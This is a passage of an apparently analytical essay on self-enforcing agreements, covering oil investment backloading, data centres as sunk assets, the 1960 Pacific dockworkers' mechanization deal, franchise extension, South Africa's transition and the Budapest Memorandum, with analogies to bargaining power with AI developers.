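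Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, use a version of this model that adds outside enforcement. The government keeps the agreement if

discounted future taxes ≥ (1 − e) × (this year's revenue − this year's tax),

where e is the probability that a court or a foreign power defeats an attempted seizure.

Suppose that e is zero and that the government values a payment next year at 80% of the same payment now. Investing 100 brings in 200 the same year, and this is the most profitable scale. Smaller investments bring in less, according to the formula 20 × √investment. Solving the model for the plan that is best for the company gives these figures:

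| Year | Company invests | Revenue the government could seize | Tax | Value to the government of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 0 | 164 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 200 | 41 | 205 |

The last column is the present value of this year's tax and all later taxes. It is never lower than the revenue, so the government never gains by seizing the project. The taxes due from year 4 deter seizure in earlier years too, which is why the company does better to pay late. If the company invested and paid the same amounts every year, its best plan would be to invest 64 and pay 32, which would be worth 320 to it, compared with 361 for the backloaded plan.

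Outside enforcement reduces the need to delay investment. If it defeated four out of five seizures, the company could invest 64 in the first year and the full 100 in the second. The company would also not have to pay the government as much to refrain from seizing the investment, so the agreement's value to the government at the start would fall from 105 to 32.

Companies do stage their investments in this way. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there". Thomas and Worrall list other precautions, such as splitting an operation across countries or using technology that the host cannot easily run without help.

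### What happened when the gunboats left

The United States, Britain and France once used force to uphold many of their companies' contracts. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the Americans and British cut off its exports, and in 1953 their intelligence services organised a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The three powers' military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year before 1967 to about one a year from then on. Expropriations across all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

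Paltseva and colleagues use this change to test the theory. Their data cover 7,450 oil and gas fields operated by 144 companies. For each field, they count the years it took to produce 66% of its 35-year output. They compare countries with strong institutional limits on the executive to countries with weak ones. If military protection had substituted for courts, its loss should have delayed production in the countries with weak limits, mainly for American, British and French companies.

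For fields that started production between 1960 and 1980, the table shows how much more delays grew after 1970 in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The last column shows the extra delay for companies from the three powers, after controlling for changes over time within each country and each company.

| | American, British and French companies | Other companies | Extra delay with full controls |
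|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 4.0 years | 0.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Start of tax payments | 5.0 years | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |

The production results fit the theory well. Companies from other countries had already been backloading before 1967, and those from the three powers then caught up. The tax results are weaker, since the 2.7-year estimate has a standard error of 2.6 and could easily be chance. The main evidence on investment comes from Paltseva and colleagues' earlier analysis of 3,494 assets belonging to seven oil majors. Investment, production and tax payments all came about two years later in countries with weak institutions.

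The data show when companies produced oil and paid taxes, but not the terms of their contracts. Some of the delay could therefore be an unplanned result of disputes that interrupted work. The cost of the delay is also very uncertain. The earlier analysis estimated about $120 million per country per year, and the 2026 draft estimated more than $1 billion. The governments' share of oil profits rose by about 20 percentage points, and Paltseva and colleagues think this left the countries better off overall despite the delay.

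A smaller test covers the opposite case. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, American troops arrived by agreement in Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Fields that started production just after the troops came were less backloaded than those that started just before, and the governments' share of profits fell. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts, though three countries are too few to prove much.

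### Why some governments still break their contracts

Governments sometimes seize oil investments, which should never happen if companies can design contracts that governments will want to keep. To find out why seizures happen, Stroebel and van Benthem studied 2,468 agreements covering 1,167 fields in 38 countries. They used a tax simulator from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie to calculate what each government would collect at different oil prices.

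A large oil company can bear price swings more easily than a government that lives on oil revenue, so the contract can serve as insurance. Suppose oil sells for either 40 or 100 a barrel, with equal probability, and costs nothing to produce. The company could pay the government a steady 60. But when the price is 100, the government would gain 40 by taking the oil, and if its breach cost is only 30, it will. To prevent this, the company has to pay at least 70 when the price is high, so to keep the average at 60 it can pay only 50 when the price is low. A government that can't be trusted to keep the contract therefore has to bear more of the price risk itself.

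The company may not know whether the government's breach cost is 30 or 45. A flat payment of 60 is safe only if the cost is 45. If 45 is likely enough, both sides may prefer a contract that offers good insurance even though it occasionally ends in seizure. Real contracts are also vulnerable because the government's revenue and the company's profit both rise almost in a straight line with the oil price, so a large price spike can make the profit worth seizing. Stroebel and van Benthem suggest that negotiators avoid writing terms for such extremes partly because raising the subject would signal distrust.

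Their results broadly support the model. Where limits on the executive were one standard deviation stronger, the government took about five cents less of each extra dollar in the oil price, so it was better insured against price changes. In a separate analysis of oil-producing countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price was associated with a 0.84-percentage-point increase in the annual probability of expropriation. These are correlations, and Stroebel and van Benthem do not claim to have shown what caused them.

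They also found that governments with more production experience were more likely to seize assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in a country's cumulative output, their proxy for its own expertise, was associated with a 0.79-point increase in the annual probability of seizure. A country that can run its own wells loses less when the foreign engineers leave. Similarly, an AI developer loses less when its researchers leave if its systems can do their work.

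### Treaties that lock in the first bargain

Outside penalties can increase what a government loses by breaking a contract, but they deter further breaches only if the government still has something to lose. The Hickenlooper Amendment, an American law of 1962, required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property and did not meet their obligations within six months. The United States used it once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several oil companies. Sri Lanka responded by nationalising nearly all the others. According to Thomas and Worrall, it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to lose.

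Bilateral investment treaties gave companies a more reliable remedy. In these treaties, two states promise to protect each other's investors, and many let an investor take the host government to an international tribunal. States began signing them in the decades of decolonisation, but they were little used until lawyers recognised in the 1990s what they could do, as Harrison (2018) recounts in *Rethinking Investment Governance*. Under such a treaty, breaking a contract can also breach the treaty, which makes it easier for the company to seize the government's assets abroad. Because those assets are outside the government's control, the penalty can still work after bargaining power at home has shifted to the government.

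Stroebel and van Benthem recommend investment treaties to oil-producing countries, because a government that can bind itself gets better terms. Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells complained in 2021 that the treaties now bind governments to bad initial contracts. In Vernon's time, a government that had signed a poor deal could expect to improve it once the mine was running. With a treaty in force, trying to do so may lead to arbitration and a large award against the government. Harrison accepts that treaties have protected investors from governments that abused their power, but thinks they now also inhibit legitimate public policy.

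These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of government. Stroebel and van Benthem assume a government that understands what it is signing and receives something for its commitment. Sauvant and Wells are concerned with governments that negotiated badly, perhaps against a company with far more experience. Locking in the terms helps the first kind of government but hurts the second. The same would be true of a binding safety agreement with an AI developer, which could leave the public stuck with weak terms if officials signed before they understood the technology.

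### Data centres as sunk assets

Like an oil well, a data centre is vulnerable mainly because its owner cannot move it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. They estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A government that can close the data centre can therefore make a serious threat. The developer could build elsewhere, but it takes about 24 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany.

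American states are in the first stage of Vernon's bargain when they compete for data centres with tax breaks. The few that have calculated the return lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales tax exemptions, according to the AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes a secretive contest that sets states and localities against each other and weakens their bargaining position. Officials often rush into negotiations over power, permits and incentives, and add community benefits only at the end.

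States that offer data centres tax breaks may be giving away more than they need to. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, losing typical state tax incentives costs a 100-megawatt data centre $338 million over its life, while a one-year delay costs $543 million. A state that can approve a project a year sooner can offer something worth more than a tax break, and could ask for inspections or safety conditions in return.

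Communities have also found that they can refuse data centres. Local opposition helped to block or stall 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *AI First* (2026), a Climate and Community Institute report by opponents of the AI race. Maine's House of Representatives passed a moratorium on large data centres in April 2026 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026), and in July New York became the first state to enact one (Quaglione, *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, 2026). Most of these campaigns concern pollution, electricity bills and subsidies, so they show that people have leverage over AI companies, but not that people will use it for safety.

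The comparison with oil becomes weaker after construction. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and companies replace them every three to six years. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which 80 goes on equipment that lasts four years. Over twelve years the owner will buy that equipment twice more, at constant prices, and spend 260 in total. More than 60% of the money is still unspent on opening day, so the investment is backloaded even if nobody planned it. A government that treats the owner badly may keep the building but lose the next two generations of chips.

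A host would also gain less from seizing a data centre than from seizing an oil field. The owner can store copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in another country, and its researchers can leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a seized model would soon fall behind. The host can tax the building, inspect it or cut its power, but it cannot easily take over the business.

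Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) found a similar pattern in 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Governments could gain bargaining power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global business. Where technology kept changing and global ties were spreading, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company might even grow stronger. Thomas and Worrall think the obsolescing bargain does extend to manufacturing, but they rely on a model, while Kobrin used data on actual firms. His description of a changing technology fits AI much better than it fits oil.

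A host government can therefore expect moderate leverage over a data centre, enough to obtain taxes or access for inspectors but probably not enough to dictate how a company trains its models worldwide. That leverage is greatest when the developer has no spare computing capacity in other countries. A government that wants inspections should still write them into the original permit, since a foreign developer might use an investment treaty to challenge conditions added later.

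### When the developer holds the wells

An AI developer is in the same position as the oil-producing government because it may later be able to manage without the staff, investors and public to whom it made promises. Backloading can help those people only while the developer expects to gain from their further cooperation. If everyone knew when the developer would stop needing its researchers, it would have no reason to keep a self-enforcing promise to them on that date. The researchers would foresee this, and the agreement would unravel backwards from that date.

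An uncertain end date does less damage to an agreement than a known one, but it still increases the share the government must receive. In the oil example, the government needed at least 40 a year, out of a yearly profit of 100, to leave a full-scale project alone. If the relationship also had a 20% chance of ending each year, the government would need 72. With a 40% chance it would need 104, which is more than the whole profit, so no self-enforcing agreement at that scale could survive. Similarly, the sooner researchers expect AI to replace them, the more of the gains they would have to leave the developer to make its promises credible. Chip suppliers are in a better position, because a developer that replaces its equipment every few years will need another delivery unless it learns to make its own.

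## The 1960 agreement between Pacific dockworkers and employers on machinery

In the late 1950s dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States expected machines to replace many of them, but they could still stop employers from using the machines. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won a large say in how its members worked through a series of strikes that began in 1934. On 18 October 1960 it agreed to give up much of that control to the employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association. In return, the employers agreed to provide a fund of $29 million and promised that no fully registered man would lose his job because of machinery.

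The union's rules kept more men on the docks than the work required. They limited sling loads of many kinds of cargo to 2,100 pounds. When goods arrived on a pallet, workers had to take them off, set them on the dock and put them on another pallet before loading them aboard. Eight men were assigned to each ship's hold, but Carlsson recounts in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that four would drink coffee and play cards while the other four worked.

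The union could have kept defending these rules, but its leaders doubted that they would last. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), they saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo from the ports, and feared that the government would impose worse terms if they held out. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers pay to end the rules. In 1959 it accepted $1.5 million to allow labour-saving machines for a year while the two sides negotiated a price for the rest.

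### What each side gave

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended any obligation to hire unnecessary men. Its main provisions were:

- Employers could decide the size of sling loads wherever the method of work had changed, within safe limits.
- Nobody had to handle the same cargo twice.
- The minimum number of men in the hold fell to four, plus two more to unload by hand or four more to load by hand.
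- If the two sides could not agree how many men a new method needed, employers could use their own number until the grievance procedure settled the matter.
- Men had to keep working during a dispute unless it concerned a genuine danger to health or safety.

The union kept the right to object to "speed up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker.

In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with the money from 1959, this came to $29 million. According to an explanation by both sides, reprinted in The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964), $3 million of each annual payment was the men's "share of the machine" and went on retirement and death benefits. The other $2 million, or $11 million over the whole period, was paid for changes to the work rules. It would fund, if necessary,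 a guarantee that average earnings would not fall below 35 hours' pay a week.

A man with 25 years' service could retire at 62 and draw $220 a month until his ordinary pension began at 65. If he stayed until 65, he received the same total, $7,920, as a lump sum. Deaths and normal retirements already removed about 4% of the men each year. The two sides expected this attrition and tight control of hiring to shrink the workforce without layoffs.

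The wage guarantee was weaker than it looked. It covered hours lost to machinery and the new rules, but not hours lost to a slump in trade. The employers' contribution was capped, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. At the basic wage of July 1963, $2 million a year would have paid each of 10,000 men for little more than one extra hour a week. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could also withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly a day's share of their annual payment.

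### The men outside the bargain

Only men who were already fully registered, known as A men, could draw on the fund. According to the joint explanation, men registered later had no claim to the money for the work rules because they were "not party to the bargain".

The B men were a probationary class below the A men and took the jobs that A men had passed over. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) reports that they paid union dues but had no vote, and did most of the work deep in the holds. Employers raised the fund through a charge on tonnage, so the B men's work helped pay for benefits they could not receive. Weir reports that in 1963 Harry Bridges, the union's president, and the employers expelled 82 B men from the docks after secret trials, without revealing the charges. More than 80% of them were Black. Weir was a fierce opponent of Bridges, so his account of the motives deserves caution,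 but the joint explanation confirms that the fund was for A men alone.

Leaving these men out let the union offer more to the members who could vote. The youngest workers had the least say in selling the old work rules, although they would live with the change the longest. Some A men objected too, and over a third of the members voted against the agreement. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier generation had handed down.

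Work also became more dangerous, at least at first. Weir cites a union bulletin showing that the accident rate rose by 20% in the first year, while the rate on the Atlantic coast fell slightly.

### From surplus to shortage

Keesling's figures on how the work changed come from the employers' association. In the cargo totals, a ton of dry bulk goods counts as a fifth of a ton.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
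|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

For six years there was plenty of work. Men moved 40% more cargo an hour in 1966 than in 1960, but cargo volume grew 57%, helped by shipments for the Vietnam War, so total hours rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), an official history of the industry's contracts, records that the wage guarantee paid out nothing in those years. By 1966 the money set aside for it had grown to $13 million, and the union shared it out as bonuses of about $1,223 for each A man who had stayed throughout. The Bureau counts 8,726 longshoremen who received the bonus, which accounts for just under $11 million.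 The rest presumably went to the clerks, whom the fund also covered.

The contract of July 1966 put the money into retirement payments instead. Employers promised $6.9 million a year for five years, and the payment to each retiring man rose from $7,920 to $13,000. Basic pay would rise by 90 cents an hour in three steps. But Keesling notes that the contract no longer guaranteed anyone a wage or a job. According to Weir, 42% of the A men voted against it, and the Bureau lists four large ports that rejected it.

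The union had given up its insurance just before it needed it, when containers, a small part of the trade in 1960, took over. The Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* estimates that containers cut the dock labour on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Total hours on the coast fell by a quarter between 1966 and 1970. The second fund ran out in 1971 with death and disability claims still unpaid. Employers later agreed to cover the shortfall, which the union put at about $890,000.

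The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mainly because the union and employers restricted recruitment. Hours worked fell by about half between 1960 and 1975. The men who kept their jobs did well. Their basic wage was $2.82 an hour in June 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966), and reached $8.37 under the 1975 contract. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the same years, so the wage bought nearly 50% more.

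### The strike of 1971

When the second contract ran out on 1 July 1971, about 15,000 dockworkers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted a full week's work or pay, and the right to pack and unpack containers, which employers were giving to warehouse workers from another union, the Teamsters. The strike closed the ports for 134 days in all, with a break of about three months after the government obtained an injunction.

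The February 1972 settlement restored the guarantee at 36 hours' pay a week for A men and 18 for B men, who had received nothing the first time. Employers had wanted to limit their spending on it to $6 million a year, and the union had refused any limit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* for 1969 to 1975 shows that the final limit was $5.2 million.

The union then lost other gains to the courts and the government. Employers had agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal, and another ruling struck down an older clause that reserved some container work for the union. The Pay Board, which President Nixon's administration used to control wages, cut the first-year raise for longshoremen from 72 cents an hour to 42. The union recovered the missing 30 cents in 1974, after wage controls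 ended and its members stopped work for a day.

FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* argues that the union lost the job security it had struck for. That seems too harsh, since the union won back a guarantee that had lapsed in 1966, and the 1973 contract again barred employers from shrinking the registered workforce except through normal departures. But the union had to close the ports for months to recover part of what it had in 1960.

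### The Atlantic coast

The International Longshoremen's Association, whose members work the ports from Maine to Texas, resisted automation for longer. Its members were sometimes more stubborn than its leaders. Time's *Labor* describes a 1960s strike that began when they rejected a contract that their own president had called the best in the union's history.

This union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. Levinson (2012) reports in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that a tax on containers was still paying for that income in New York decades later, in 2005. The tax raised more money as containers spread, whereas the Pacific fund stayed the same size however much work the machines took over.

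The Atlantic union has also kept its consent to new machinery as leverage. In October 2024 its members struck for three days, and employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years, but the two sides left automation for later talks. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated terminals and set staffing conditions for partly automated equipment. It expires in 2030, when employers who want more automation will have to negotiate again.

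Dockworkers' fortunes on both coasts depended on where the ships went as well as on what their unions had signed, so it would be too simple to conclude that resistance paid better. Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports, which brought work to dockworkers there. San Francisco, where the Pacific union was based, lost its cargo to Oakland, which had more space and better rail and road links.

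### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million under the first agreement, roughly seven times what employers paid into the fund. Keesling calculates savings by taking the hours that each year's cargo would have needed at 1960 productivity, subtracting the hours actually worked, and valuing the difference at that year's labour cost. As a check on Carlsson's estimate, applying this method to Keesling's data gives about $160 million for 1961 to 1966. Keesling himself puts the savings at nearly $4.1 billion by 1977.

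These sums exaggerate what the union's consent was worth. Employers had to buy cranes and new ships to achieve the later savings, and Keesling does not deduct that expense. The men received higher wages as well as the fund. The union could not have kept the old rules forever, so without a deal it would have got less than a comparison with 1960 implies.

The union's clearer mistake was to accept a fixed payment. By the same method, the annual saving grew from less than $1 million in 1961 to about $63 million in 1966, while the employers' payment stayed at $5 million. In May 1966 employers offered the union half of the wage costs they would save by removing further restrictions, but the final contract provided a fixed $6.9 million a year. By 1970 the annual saving relative to 1966 productivity was about $97 million. Much of it came from containers and might not have counted under the offer,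 but if only a seventh had counted, the union's half would have equalled the fixed payment.

The fixed sum protected the men if the machines saved less than expected, and in the first year it was worth far more than any share of the savings. Older men, who would soon retire, had good reason to prefer it. A minimum payment plus a share of later savings would have suited younger men better, but many of them had no vote.

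Employers kept their main promises, although they had an opportunity for hold-up. The union relaxed its rules at the start and employers paid in instalments, so employers could have stopped paying once the new methods were in place. But the union could still close every major port on the coast, and it regularly renegotiated wages and conditions with them. Jointly appointed trustees and binding arbitration also helped, though employers would have had less reason to respect either if a strike could no longer hurt them.

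The union needed the same power to deal with everything the agreement did not cover. Levinson describes an endless series of disputes over record-keeping, repairs and warehouse work. Computers and containers moved this work away from the docks in ways he thinks nobody could have foreseen in 1960. In 2012 a few hundred striking clerks in Southern California disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day, because thousands of other dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines. By then many longshoremen earned more than $100,000 a year.

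Mechanisation had left fewer dockworkers, but the ports still could not run without them. Engineers at an AI developer cannot count on remaining essential as AI automates their work.

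## Political settlements made before one side lost power

The Pacific dockworkers could still strike after they gave up their work rules, so employers had a reason to keep paying. People who bargain over political power often lose their leverage once they settle. A crowd that frightens a government one year may be impossible to gather the next, and a ruling minority that accepts free elections will not get another chance to set the terms. The poor of nineteenth-century Europe, white South Africans, and the government of newly independent Ukraine all had to reach a settlement while others still needed or feared them.

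### Why elites widened the vote

In the early nineteenth century, small wealthy elites governed most Western countries. A century later most men could vote, and the rich paid more tax. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why elites accepted a reform that would cost them so much when they could have kept power and paid the poor to stay calm. They answer that the poor would not have believed the payments would last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cites this paper in its account of the research behind that year's economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

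In their model the poor are the majority and can seize the country's wealth by revolting, though a revolt destroys part of it. They can revolt only in certain years, for example when a war or slump has brought people onto the streets. The elite will offer whatever prevents a revolt in such a year, but it has no reason to pay anything in a quiet one. The poor foresee this, so they put little value on a promise of permanent help if they will rarely be strong enough to insist on it. The same commitment problem leads a declining state to fight.

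The elite can solve the problem by giving the poor the vote. The poor then set taxes themselves, whether or not there is unrest, and no longer depend on the elite's promises.

Suppose a poor household has 50 a year without help and 100 a year if taxes on the rich are as high as they can usefully go. After a revolt it would have 80. It values next year's income at 80% of this year's, so a steady income is worth five times its annual amount. The vote is then worth 500 to the household and a revolt 400. If the elite keeps power and pays as much as it can in years of unrest, but nothing in quiet years, the household's prospects during unrest are worth

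300 + 200 × q,

where q is the chance of unrest in any later year. If q is 0.2, this comes to 340. The household would do better to revolt, and only the vote will stop it. If q is 0.8, it comes to 460, and the elite can stay in power by paying.

Acemoglu and Robinson think the poor are less likely to get the vote when they can threaten the elite often. They think this explains why Germany's rulers created a welfare state but kept parliament weak until the upheaval that followed the First World War. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Workers were less organised in Britain and France, where elites widened the vote sooner.

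Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. France, one of their own cases, is a counterexample. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties.

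### Whether British elites feared a revolution

Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister who began the process, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Historians disagree about how likely a revolution was, and some think the radicals were bluffing.

Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that most of the elite could have gained from a wider vote even if nobody had threatened them. When few people can vote, politicians win by giving jobs and favours to those who might switch sides, and loyal voters get little. In a larger electorate each favour wins a smaller share of the vote, so politicians offer more services that benefit everyone. British cities badly needed these services in the 1830s, when life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 and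 cholera spread beyond the poor districts. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads.

Lizzeri and Persico also point out that spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. If elites had widened the vote to commit themselves to helping the poor, this spending should have risen. They do not deny that fear played a part, and regard their explanation as complementary to Acemoglu and Robinson's.

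Research on the votes gives some support to both sides. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) maps 2,818 riots by farm labourers, most of them between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Constituencies with more riots within ten kilometres moved further towards candidates who favoured reform. By the paper's lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. But *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, also by Aidt and Franck, finds that rural riots did not influence members in the vote of March 1831, when the House of Commons backed the bill by 302 to 301. Urban riots had some effect, though petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Members also tended to support the bill if their area stood to gain seats. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have decided the result. *The threat of revolution can play a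 pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a wider survey by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, concludes that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

The 1832 Act was a weak commitment to the poor. It enlarged the electorate only from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, and the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a commitment. The fall in poor relief after 1832 is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the poor had not gained control. The 1867 Act made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency, which gave workers a way to obtain reforms. Parliament legalised strikes and introduced universal education within a few years, but pensions and unemployment insurance did not come until the Liberal government of 1906 to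 1914.

### What white South Africans secured

By 1990 South Africa's white government was negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement of the Black majority. White people were little more than a tenth of the population and would lose any free election. But they still ran the army, the civil service and most large businesses, so the ANC had good reason to want their cooperation. The two sides and several smaller parties agreed on an interim constitution in 1993, before the first election open to everyone in April 1994. It contained several protections for the minority:

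- Any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could appoint a deputy president, and any party with 20 could claim a share of cabinet posts. This would last for five years.
- The state could expropriate property only for public purposes and had to pay just compensation, which a court would set if the owner disagreed.
- Nine provinces would elect their own governments, with powers over services such as schools and health care.
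- Civil servants would keep their jobs and pensions, and people who had committed political crimes could receive amnesty.
- The new parliament would write the permanent constitution, but needed a two-thirds majority and had to follow 34 agreed principles. A new Constitutional Court would check that it had done so.

In 1992, Joe Slovo, a leading communist allied with the ANC, proposed a time limit on power-sharing. This "sunset clause" made power-sharing easier for the ANC to accept, because the ANC knew it would eventually govern alone.

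Power-sharing was one of the weaker protections. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, won 82 seats in 1994, but the ANC won 252. The National Party's leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president, but the ANC had a large majority in the cabinet and the National Party had no veto. When the permanent constitution of 1996 did not extend compulsory power-sharing, the party left the government, almost three years before the arrangement would have expired.

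The agreed principles had more effect. In September 1996 the Constitutional Court refused to approve parliament's first draft of the permanent constitution, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution did. Parliament had to revise the text before the court accepted it in December. The ANC had won the election by then, but it could not drop the principles it had agreed to beforehand.

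### Why the majority held back from higher taxes

South Africa's new constitution left the central government free to tax the rich heavily, but Inman and Rubinfeld (2013), in *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa*, think the federal structure discouraged this. They describe a "hostage game" in which the majority controls tax rates through the central government, while the economic elite runs some of the provinces, which provide services that poorer people depend on. If the central government taxes the elite too heavily, the elite can let those services deteriorate.

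Suppose that moderate taxes and good services are worth 100 a year to the majority. The highest possible taxes would bring it 130 in the first year but only 90 a year after that, because the province would respond by running down its schools and clinics. The majority does better with moderate taxes if it values next year's benefits at 75% or more of this year's. Otherwise it will choose the highest taxes. Inman and Rubinfeld likewise conclude that the structure depends on the majority's patience. In a summary of their argument, they write that it has left the average member of both groups better off than under continued apartheid.

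This agreement is self-enforcing because each side can harm the other every year, so neither has to trust the other. But the theory relies heavily on a few provinces. In 1994 the National Party won only the Western Cape, and the ANC joined the government there in 2001 and led it from 2004 to 2009. During those five years the elite had no province it could use to retaliate, yet the top rate of income tax stayed at 40%. The central government may have been at least as worried that investors and skilled workers would leave the country. That risk would also have given the elite continuing leverage, but the leverage would not have come from the constitution.

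### The dispute over land

Property protection lasted much longer than power-sharing, though not in its original form. The permanent constitution lets the state expropriate property in the public interest, which explicitly includes land reform, and market value is only one of the factors that determine compensation. Even so, redistribution was slow. A government audit in 2017 found that white people owned 72% of individually owned farmland.

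In 2018 South Africa's parliament began work on a constitutional amendment to allow expropriation without compensation. When the National Assembly voted in December 2021, 204 members supported it, short of the 267 it needed. Its opponents included both defenders of property rights and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a left-wing party that thought the amendment did not go far enough. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which permits zero compensation in certain cases, such as when an owner has abandoned the land. The Democratic Alliance, a member of his coalition, challenged the law in court.

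South Africa's property clause still gave white landowners a way to resist changes to the bargain thirty years after they lost power. Many Black South Africans believe it has preserved the results of earlier dispossession. The clause was valuable to the white minority because it was hard to change, which also made it harmful to people who had never agreed that the original distribution was fair.

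### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Russia and the United States both wanted them removed. In January 1994 the three countries' presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would provide financial help.

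Russia, Ukraine and the United States arranged part of their exchange in stages. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads. Either side could stop if the other did not deliver. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Ukraine also wanted protection from attack. On 5 December 1994 it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three powers made these commitments:

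- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows
- not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests
- to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state
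- to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not promise to defend Ukraine. If one of them invaded with conventional weapons, the other two only had to consult. The text includes no penalty, no court or arbitrator, and no deadline for consultations. Even the promise to go to the Security Council was weak, because all three powers can veto its decisions.

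The title also differs between the three equally valid language versions. The English version refers to "security assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian versions use a word that normally means "guarantees". American negotiators had avoided the stronger word in English because it might have implied a duty to fight. But the commitments themselves are the same in each language, so a stronger English title would not have entitled Ukraine to military help.

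### What happened in 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014 and annexed it, breaking its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force. Ukraine asked for consultations, and American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not join them. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had signed no agreements with it.

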